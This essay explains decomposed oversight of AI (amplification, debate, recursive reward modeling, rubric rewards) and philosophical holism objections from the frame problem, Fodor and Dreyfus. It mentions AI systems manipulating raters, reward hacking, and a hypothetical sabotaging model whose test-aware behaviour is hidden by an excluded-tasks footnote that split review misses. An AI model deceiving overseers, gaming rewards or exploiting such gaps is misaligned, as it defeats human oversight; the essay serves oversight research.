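# Holism arguments against AI and the limits of oversight by task decomposition

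## How a hard judgment can be overseen by splitting it up

In decomposed oversight, people supervise an AI system's answer by splitting the judgment of it into smaller judgments, checking those, and combining the results. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the non-profit Ought set out its main forms around 2018 for answers too long or too specialised for one person to judge. Hubert Dreyfus, Jerry Fodor and other philosophers had made arguments from the 1960s on that bear on whether this can work. They argued that intelligent judgment depends on an open-ended background of knowledge and skill, and that nobody can assemble such judgment from separate explicit steps. They were writing about building intelligent machines rather than supervising them, so it isn't obvious which of their arguments apply to oversight.

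### Why some outputs are too hard to judge

People train AI systems in large part by judging what the systems produce. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drives well. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network are harder to score because no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge what the system does, and the real outcome, such as growth over several years, arrives too slowly to train on. Developers can instead use a proxy such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard on a proxy may learn to manipulate the people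 who give the ratings.

A task can be hard to judge for reasons other than its size. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the examples of machine code, the internal activity of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, single out tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. Their main example is assessing whether a new AI system is safe. Training on human approval adds to the problem in such tasks, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

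Non-expert reviewers already do worse than AI systems on many questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to answer 952 test questions on factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Scalable oversight is the general name for research on how limited human effort can supervise such systems. Decomposed oversight is one branch of it.

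### The four steps

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a 300-page report concluding that a new AI system tries to sabotage its users' work in only one task out of 10,000. The regulator has to decide whether the report supports that conclusion, but has only one reviewer with two days to spare.

The reviewer begins by choosing subquestions. Did the tests resemble the work that users will give the system? Did the developer run them as described? Do the results support the headline figure? Each subquestion may split again, so the questions form a tree with the original at its root. The leaves are the subtasks that someone judges directly, such as whether the table on page 112 supports the figure on page 4.

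Someone must then decide what each judge sees. For this leaf, it could be the table, the sentence on page 4 and half a page defining "sabotage attempt". A small context keeps the work short and lets many people work at once. It also means that whatever the reviewer left out cannot affect the verdict.

A person may judge a leaf, or an AI system that people have reason to trust may do it, and the verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a probability. In this example, the table lists three attempts in 30,000 tasks, the arithmetic is right, and the judge answers yes.

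Recombination turns the judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole. The reviewer might accept the report only if every leaf passes, or add up weighted scores, or read all the sub-answers and decide. Suppose the developer discloses in a footnote on page 231 that it excluded every task in which the system remarked that it might be under test. The judge of page 231 finds the footnote clear and the exclusions correctly listed. The judge of page 112 has already approved the arithmetic. Every leaf passes, but the conclusion may still be false because nobody considered the footnote and the arithmetic together. The interface between two parts is the information that must pass between them before anyone can combine their results correctly, and here it included the footnote.

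*Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists three properties of a good split: it can be repeated until the parts are simple, people can complete the parts independently, and the partial solutions combine to solve the original problem. In the example, working independently makes the results harder to combine.

The procedure relies on the hypothesis of factored cognition, which is that many small, mostly independent tasks, each with little context, are enough for complex thinking. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Every copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. Nobody in the resulting tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes or knows the big picture. Ought asks which problems the tree could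 solve and which, if any, it could not.

### Producing an answer and evaluating it

People can split up the work of producing an answer, which Ought calls factored generation, or the work of checking a finished answer, which it calls factored evaluation. In factored generation, for example, a participant who has to list all the nouns in a sentence would delegate pieces of the sentence. Decomposed oversight needs only factored evaluation, in which a participant sees two candidate answers and has to decide which is better.

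Ought first had participants generate answers through small tasks, then switched in March 2019 to having them evaluate answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that ability out of small tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. When participants had to generate the answer, any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Comparing answers also yields a reward for training, whereas a demonstration does not show how bad it would be to depart from it.

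The experiments that followed resembled the safety-report case. A judge had to settle a question about a music review while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed answers, but one answered honestly and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question went to a fresh judge, who had to decide between two new answers under the same limits. The trees of questions still grew large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

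Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, but Leike and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears when the answer is a bare yes or no. To check "yes, the system is safe", a reviewer would have to repeat the whole investigation. The advantage returns if the reviewer also demands an explanation, which is typically easier to assess than to write. A safety report is such an explanation, and a reviewer can split up the argument it gives for its conclusion.

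### Four proposals

In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a human expert answers questions with the help of copies of an AI agent. The expert puts a series of subquestions to the agent and uses the replies to write an answer. Training then teaches the agent to give that answer directly. The improved agent assists in the next round, so the team stays a little ahead of the agent it trains. Given a hundred-page document, the expert would look only at small parts. The split need not be efficient, as long as the replies help at all. In experiments, the agent learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a graph, almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written program took the expert's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks. Christiano and colleagues grant that solving the pieces independently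 can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole. The trained agent may still treat the problem as a whole, since the split is used only to generate its training data.

The idealised form of this process is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. HCH leaves out all training errors, which leaves only the question of whether such a tree of people would reach good judgments.

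In recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people first train a simple agent using a reward model, which learns from their feedback how they would score an outcome. That agent helps them evaluate a more capable one, which can help with the next. To evaluate an agent that writes fantasy novels, a user would score the novel with help from assistant agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The list of aspects to assess has to be complete, because training may push an unassessed aspect in any direction. One assistant could propose the list and another could look for omissions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes grow from one agent to the next.

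In debate, opposing AI agents choose which parts of a problem the judge examines. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent might defend the sabotage figure; the other would quote the footnote on page 231, and the judge would not need to read the rest of the report. A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, down to a statement that the judge can assess. The judge has almost nothing to recombine, because the result at the end of that path stands in for the result of the whole tree. There is mathematical support for this inference when both sides play optimally. With real judges, it depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

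Process supervision splits a model's written reasoning into steps and rewards each one, while outcome supervision rewards only the complete attempt. Step-by-step rewards show where an attempt went wrong, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes, and can catch a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision on the mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

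### Present uses

Developers now use a simple form of the procedure to train models on tasks that have no single correct answer. They write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, for each prompt. A language model then judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

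Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Suppose a model must summarise the safety report. The rubric gives 5 for stating the sabotage rate correctly, 3 for mentioning the excluded tasks and −2 for claiming that the tests prove the system safe. A summary that states the rate correctly, omits the exclusions and doesn't claim proof scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The omission may well make the whole summary misleading, but it lowers the score by 0.3 whatever else the summary contains. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality.

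Rubrics split up the criteria but not the text. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads the full question and response together with a single criterion. This restricts the judge much less than Ought's 650-character limit.

Tests with human reviewers come closer to the original aim. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split the questions it was unsure about into subquestions, answer those, and pass to a person any subquestion on which its confidence fell below 0.8. The model then combined the answers. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on a fact-checking set, but not at all on three sets that tested for deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subquestions covered a conversation's topic but missed whether the AI was being deceptive. The test had only 122 questions across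 eight datasets, so the separate figures are rough.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix this on 3,957 questions by having the model state the overall objective and explain how each part related to it. Groups of three raters were 64.5% accurate with the split and 62.5% accurate without it. On the questions that the comparison model, Google's Gemini, had got wrong, they were 21.8% accurate with the split and 36.2% accurate without it. The comparison is observational, so the split may not have caused the whole difference. The second pair of numbers matters more for oversight, because a reviewer's job is to catch the model's errors.

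*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Bowkis and colleagues still count scalable oversight among the two leading candidates for training AI systems to do safety research that people cannot easily check. They doubt that debate or recursive reward modeling is adequate in its current form, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions and so may all fail together.

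### The holism objection

Holism is the view that the meaning, support or correctness of a part depends on the whole to which it belongs. If holism is true of a judgment, the judge of a leaf lacks some of the information that determines the right verdict, however careful they are. The reviewer cannot simply attach the missing context, because that requires knowing beforehand which other pages, or which facts outside the report, matter to the leaf. Philosophers call this the relevance problem, the question of how a reasoner finds what matters to a situation without examining everything it knows. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly worry that checking an AI model one neuron at a time would miss deception, because deception lies in how the components interact. On the holist's view, the reviewer must choose at every leaf between handing over a few pages, which risks a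 wrong verdict, and handing over the whole report, which defeats the purpose of splitting it.

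## The frame problem and the claim that anything may be relevant

The relevance problem grew out of a difficulty in writing programs that reason in logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, from explicit premises, that a person who looks up someone's phone number and dials it will end up talking to them. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They could add that as a premise, but a longer plan would need many more like it. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Philosophers later applied the name to a wider question about how anyone finds what is relevant, and Jerry Fodor used it to argue that ordinary computation cannot explain human judgment.

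### The technical frame problem

The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. An object has whatever colour someone has just painted it, and an object is wherever someone has just moved it.

Object A is red and is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the rules imply only that A is now in the garden. They imply that A is blue just after the painting, but they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

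A designer can supply the missing facts by writing frame axioms. One would state that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. If there are 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes two properties, the designer writes 200 rules about what changes and 49,800 about what doesn't. A blanket rule such as "whatever is blue stays blue" would replace many of these axioms, but it is false because people repaint things.

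The designer wants to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this default the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. A default has to allow new information to remove conclusions. If we learn that someone moved A into a pot of paint, for example, we should withdraw the conclusion that A kept its colour. Nobody can list every such exception beforehand.

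Non-monotonic logics allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. McCarthy's version, circumscription, labels exceptions "abnormal" and assumes no more abnormality than the premises force on it. Let T(f, s) mean that fact f is true in situation s, and let AB(f, e, s) mean that event e, happening in s, is abnormal with respect to f. The law of inertia is then

$$T(f,s) \wedge \neg AB(f,e,s) \rightarrow T(f,\mathrm{result}(e,s))$$

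In words, a fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a very short story, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a living man. The premises include the law of inertia, the rule that loading a gun makes it loaded, and the rule that firing a loaded gun at a living man kills him. His death counts as an abnormality because his being alive does not persist. In the intended story, the man dies from the shot, and this is the only abnormality. In another story, the only abnormality is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man survives. Neither story is possible without its abnormality, so the logic rules out neither and yields only that the man is alive or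 dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the story in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the intended answer, since the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott thought that such a fix conceded the main point, because it was the preference for late abnormalities that produced the answer. Other kinds of default reasoning would need other preferences, each with its own justification. Even this preference has limits, since it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded if several years passed between the loading and the shot.

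In 1991, Raymond Reiter returned to classical logic with a solution that uses one rule for each property, listing everything that can change it. For colour, the rule is that an object has colour c after an action exactly when the action painted it c, or it had colour c already and the action did not paint it another colour. About N rules replace M × N. Lormand (1998) points out in *Frame Problem* that the designer has to assume that all the possible causes of a change are known. Under the colour rule, for example, an object that falls into a pot of paint keeps its old colour.

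Researchers have since extended these methods to simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem more or less solved. These solutions work when a designer has already chosen which properties and causes to include. Fodor made this point by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Logic can easily represent that change, but once fridgeons are included, it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. A designer leaves fridgeons out because they plainly don't matter. The wider frame problem is how a machine could make such choices itself.

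### Dennett's robots and the teacup

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in memory but does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb.

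The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The last robot, R2D1, labels each consequence relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to the list of things it must ignore, when the bomb goes off.

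R2D1 saves no work, because it has to examine each fact to learn that the fact can be ignored. A working robot would have to leave most of what it knows unexamined and still notice the bomb. Dennett argues that better knowledge wouldn't help. He imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, such as 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon, 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, and 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. R1D1 would still have to find the entry about the bomb in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the old problem of induction, which concerns what our evidence entitles us to expect.

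The designers also can't draw up a complete list of what to ignore. Dennett borrows an example from McCarthy, a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a two-seat boat. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If we exclude it, he suggests a helicopter, and when we explain the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. No finite set of additions to the puzzle would satisfy him. Most people ignore all these possibilities without thinking of them, yet they would change their answer at once if told that the boat has no oars.

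Some AI researchers tried to achieve this selective attention by giving programs stereotypes, which were descriptions of typical situations that determined what the program attended to and took for granted. Dennett found that such programs did well when events followed the stereotype or a variation the designers had foreseen, but typically could not recover when events went differently. He notes that people use stereotypes too, but have some deeper understanding to fall back on.

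In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and has to update its stored facts. The location of the cup has changed, and so has the location of any spoon in it, but the room temperature and the teapot's location have not. A simple robot could check every fact in its database, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have to check everything it knew each time it moved an arm.

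Most symbolic AI programs avoid the search with what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts that an action directly concerns and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it would update the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but it would not look for a spoon. This is quick and usually good enough, but it leaves the robot with a false belief about the spoon, which may matter later.

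The sleeping dog strategy also gives the robot no way to tell whether it has updated enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". To stop once it has considered the relevant consequences, the robot would have to know which ones are relevant, and that depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, whereas one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then need rules for recognising the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

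McDermott and Hayes protested that none of this has anything to do with the original frame problem, and Lormand agrees that the connection is superficial. They seem to be right. Reiter's rules would not have helped R2D1, whose difficulty has nothing to do with how many axioms its designers wrote. But if the two problems are separate, logicians' success with the technical one is not evidence that anyone has solved the relevance problem. Dennett did not think this problem counted against AI in particular. People make midnight snacks without being paralysed by irrelevant consequences, so some physical process handles relevance tolerably well, and every theory of thinking must explain how.

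### Fodor's argument

According to *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the brain. He doubted only that this account could cover all of the mind.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he distinguished perception and language from the central systems that form beliefs. Perception and language depend on modules, which can use only a restricted store of information. Fodor called this restriction encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal after you have measured them. Your knowledge of their length makes no difference to how they look. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, grants that perception involves inference but doubts that it is unencapsulated.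 Belief is different, because anything you know may change your mind. His argument about belief has five steps:

1. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. This is isotropy.
2. How well the evidence supports a belief depends on features of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. This is the Quinean property.
3. People form beliefs in ways that respond to such support, so central thought cannot work from a fixed store of information.
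4. Computation is local, in that each operation responds only to the form of the representations it works on.
5. Therefore local computation cannot account for how people form beliefs.

The premises about support come from the philosophy of science. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis alone. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, but the prediction also depended on an assumption about which planets were pulling on Uranus. They kept Newton's law, gave up that assumption, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually replaced Newton's. The discrepancy alone did not show which belief was wrong in either case.

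In 1951, W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. On his view, experience tests our beliefs as a group, and when a prediction fails we may revise any of them, as long as we adjust enough of the others. Philosophers call this confirmation holism.

Fodor separated two claims within it. One, isotropy, is that support for a hypothesis can come from any area of knowledge. He remarked that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone thought of a connection between them. He considered analogy the purest case, because it brings in knowledge from a field that nobody had thought relevant. Charles Darwin, for instance, got a central idea of natural selection from an essay on human population growth.

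The Quinean property is that support for a hypothesis depends partly on how it fits with everything else we believe. If two hypotheses fit the same observations but one would force us to complicate many of our other beliefs, we prefer the other. Nobody can find this advantage by inspecting the preferred hypothesis on its own.

The argument here also uses the premise that computation is local. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor points out that the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow greatly complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but hardly at all if you meant to drive. The thought has the same form either way, so a process that responded only to its form could not determine how much it complicates your plans.

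One way out is to let the computation work on the thought and the plan together or, if necessary, on everything the person believes. The form of that one enormous representation would then reflect how well a belief fits with the others. Fodor's answer was that no mind could process its entire belief system every time it made up its mind. That is plausible, but it changes his argument from a claim that computation can't take the whole belief system into account to a claim that doing so requires too much processing.

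Fodor's account of how people form beliefs is also open to question. Duhem and Quine wrote about when evidence supports a theory, and Fodor assumed that individual minds work in much the same way as scientific confirmation. But science involves many people, who often have decades to find out that botany bears on astronomy, while someone deciding whether the milk has gone off has a few seconds and may settle it by the smell. Evidence can be isotropic even if people rarely draw on seemingly unrelated facts in ordinary thinking.

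### Replies to Fodor

Search engines are a counterexample to Fodor if we read him as claiming that a process with access to everything must be too slow. If you type "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine uses an index to find every page that mentions both, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. Access to a large store is therefore fast as long as the request is specific. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, points out that somebody had to think of bananas and mandolins. The index doesn't explain how a reasoner comes to suspect that those two subjects bear on the question. Similarly, a reviewer of a long safety report could find every mention of "excluded" in a second, but only once it had occurred to them that the developer might have left something out.

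Another reply is that people aren't very good at this either. McDermott pointed out that they often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need. A chess novice, for example, can see the whole board and still lose the queen. Herbert Simon and others developed theories of bounded rationality, which describe how a reasoner with limited time can do reasonably well by using shortcuts. If human thinking consists of such shortcuts, a computational theory has to explain only our patchy sensitivity to what is relevant, and Fodor's description of central thought sets too high a standard.

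This weakens Fodor's argument, because his step from how evidence works to how minds work assumes that people are quite good at responding to everything they know. He replied that a short cut still has to determine what to consider and what to leave out, and that calling this a heuristic does not explain how the mind does it. People miss many relevant facts, but they also notice, without consciously searching, that the bomb is on the wagon. A theory of bounded rationality has to explain those successes as well as the mistakes.

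In *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010), Richard Samuels argued that some of the objections are worrying only if people are far better at finding what is relevant than they really are. Others attribute views to computationalists that they need not hold. He considered the rest hard research questions that any account of cognition, computational or not, has to answer. If Samuels is right, Fodor has not proved that computation cannot determine what is relevant. But Samuels did not supply the missing mechanism, so his argument is of little practical help to anyone trying to build one.

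Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a model, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which no central process searches for what is relevant. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each responsible for its own area, and a shared "global workspace" brings their contributions together one after another. This would explain how knowledge from an unexpected field could enter a train of thought without an exhaustive search. It also moves part of the difficulty into the specialist processes, since each must somehow detect when its own knowledge is relevant, and something must determine which contributions enter the workspace.

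### Language models

Researchers have begun to test language models on both problems. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, as well as DeepSeek-V3. Each test describes a small world, such as a depot with trucks, crates and hoists, and a series of up to 19 actions. The model then has to answer questions about the result.

The models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action did not affect, and sometimes failed to update objects that it did. When a model moved a block from the top of another block to the table, it might record the moved block correctly but miss that the other block now had nothing on top of it. Wu and Liu connect these mistakes with the classical frame problem and its relatives, but they describe the mistakes without counting them. The connection is also loose, because a language model shares only the task with the early logic programs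 and has no list of frame axioms that could grow too long.

Wu and Liu reduced the errors by handling each action in turn with a separate call to the model. Each call includes the current state of every object, a description of how the domain works and one action, and the model writes out the complete new state. For questions about the effects of actions in the depot, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 91% and DeepSeek-V3's from 81% to 86%, but it lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 58% to 44%. In a domain whose opening description lists every connection between locations, the method also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the overall state, from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the model had trouble finding the relevant information in so much text.

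In these toy worlds, someone can write down the complete state, so nothing relevant lies outside it. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The results show that language models could make frame-like errors even in simple settings, but they don't measure how often current models do.

Language models also fit Fodor's premises less well than the programs of his time did. A classical program applies rules to a few stored sentences at a time. A language model can use all the text in its context, along with what it learned in training, to produce each word. Its output can therefore depend on how a sentence fits with everything around it, which Fodor thought local computation could not manage. This doesn't remove the relevance problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers have argued that the problem arises for neural networks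 too, since a system that can use everything must still give weight to the right things.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested that ability more directly by asking 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to act as a city guide and choose a route to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including a building about to collapse, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in flower, and the models had to say which mattered. The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to go on to a museum by train. This made the train delays important, though they need not affect a walk to the library.

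Several of the commercial models scored consistently well on a scale that covered the choice of facts, the response to the new information and the quality of the explanation. The open models, which were much smaller, varied more. The test used only one scenario, so it gives weak support for a general conclusion. It also left out the part of the task that Fodor considered hardest. A real guide would have to recall the unsafe building and the late trains from everything they knew about the city, whereas Oka's models only had to choose from a list of ten.

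## Dreyfus on background understanding and skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that people notice and make sense of particular facts because they already understand the situation they are in. He called this unstated, practical understanding the background. He doubted that people find what matters by choosing from a list of facts, however long. Much of the background is skill, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger. Dreyfus took the idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and used it to argue against AI researchers for more than forty years. He revised the argument several times, partly in answer to critics.

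### The racehorse and the chess piece

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, examined the field's progress for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold from lead.

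Dreyfus's main example was a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and a program limited to these might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner, may decide a particular race. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Random checks wouldn't help, because the program would need a list to draw them from and nobody could complete the list. Dreyfus thought that people keep these possibilities on the "fringes of consciousness", where they need no examination but can still come to mind. The robots in Dennett's story, nineteen years later, faced the same difficulty.

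Dreyfus also described a circle in language, where the meaning of a word depends on its context and the word contributes to that context. A program that needs exact meanings would therefore have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any one of them. He found the same circle in chess. To evaluate a position, a program has to know which pieces are in danger. That depends on which pieces defend them, who is ahead and whether an exchange allows a forced mate, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. The programmer can break the circle with a crude definition of danger, but then the program plays crudely. A human player makes the idea of danger only as precise as the move requires.

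Dreyfus concluded from such cases that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, draughts and elementary logic, and could make limited progress on chess and harder mathematics. He thought everyday language and ill-defined problems would require machines of an entirely different kind. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player, for example, could pick out the interesting part of the board, and a machine could count out the possible moves there.

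### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, thought that most of this was confused. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered the circle with a pair of equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

The equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 can be solved even though the value of each unknown depends on the other. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Mutual dependence is a problem only for a method that has to settle one unknown before it considers the next. A definition of danger that mentions danger need not be circular either. Programmers routinely define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, which works because each step leads to a smaller number and the definition states the factorial of 0 directly.

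Papert also gave a working example, a program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a line drawing of a scene into separate objects. Where one edge ran into another to form a T, the join alone did not show which surrounding regions belonged to the background. The program combined many of these ambiguous joins to interpret the whole scene.

Papert accused Dreyfus of two recurring fallacies. One was to compare machines with a superhuman human, since most people at the racecourse don't know about the goldenrod either. The other was to conclude that no procedure could do a task because Dreyfus couldn't think of one. For instance, Dreyfus had claimed that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer lines point by point would see them as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs already made an error in the same direction as people. He also complained that Dreyfus judged every possible digital computer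 by the small machines of the first decade, and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with only Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

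The equations resolve the circularity but not the problem in the racehorse example, because whoever wrote them had already decided that x and y were the only unknowns, while a bettor has no list of what might matter. Papert's reply that people miss things too is fair, but, like the appeal to bounded rationality against Fodor, it doesn't explain how people succeed when they do. When Dreyfus restated his case four years later, he gave much more attention to how a program could choose the relevant facts.

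### Four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the researchers' optimism to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in on/off operations, as a computer's switches do. Dreyfus treated this as a question for neuroscience and thought the evidence was against it, since the rate at which a nerve fires seemed to carry information. He added that the assumption wouldn't help the researchers even if it were true, because the brain might be a huge network of randomly connected on/off units and still not follow any rules of reasoning.

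The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. Dreyfus argued that neither the experiments nor the general arguments supported it. Researchers mostly took it for granted because they could not see how else a mind could work.

The epistemological assumption is that people's knowledge can be expressed in formal rules, whether or not their minds use those rules. An astronomer can describe a planet's orbit with equations even though the planet doesn't solve them, and a programmer might hope to describe skilled behaviour in the same way. Dreyfus objected that a rule has to be applied to cases, and someone can apply it wrongly. A second rule for applying the first would also have to be applied.

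The ontological assumption, which is about the world rather than the mind, holds that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts whose meanings don't depend on the situation. For example, John McCarthy's proposed reasoning program represented being at home as a fact about a person's physical state. Dreyfus pointed out that you can be at home while standing in the backyard. You can also stand inside a house you own and not be at home, if you haven't moved in yet. Being at home depends on owning or renting the place, on where someone lives and on what people count as a home, and these depend on further facts of the same kind.

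### The regress of contexts

Dreyfus's case against the ontological assumption began with the sentence "The box was in the pen." Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, used it in a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, suggested giving the program elementary facts about the sizes of objects. Dreyfus replied that those facts aren't enough, because the reader also has to know the setting to know what the usual sizes imply. If someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be a tiny device inside a fountain pen.

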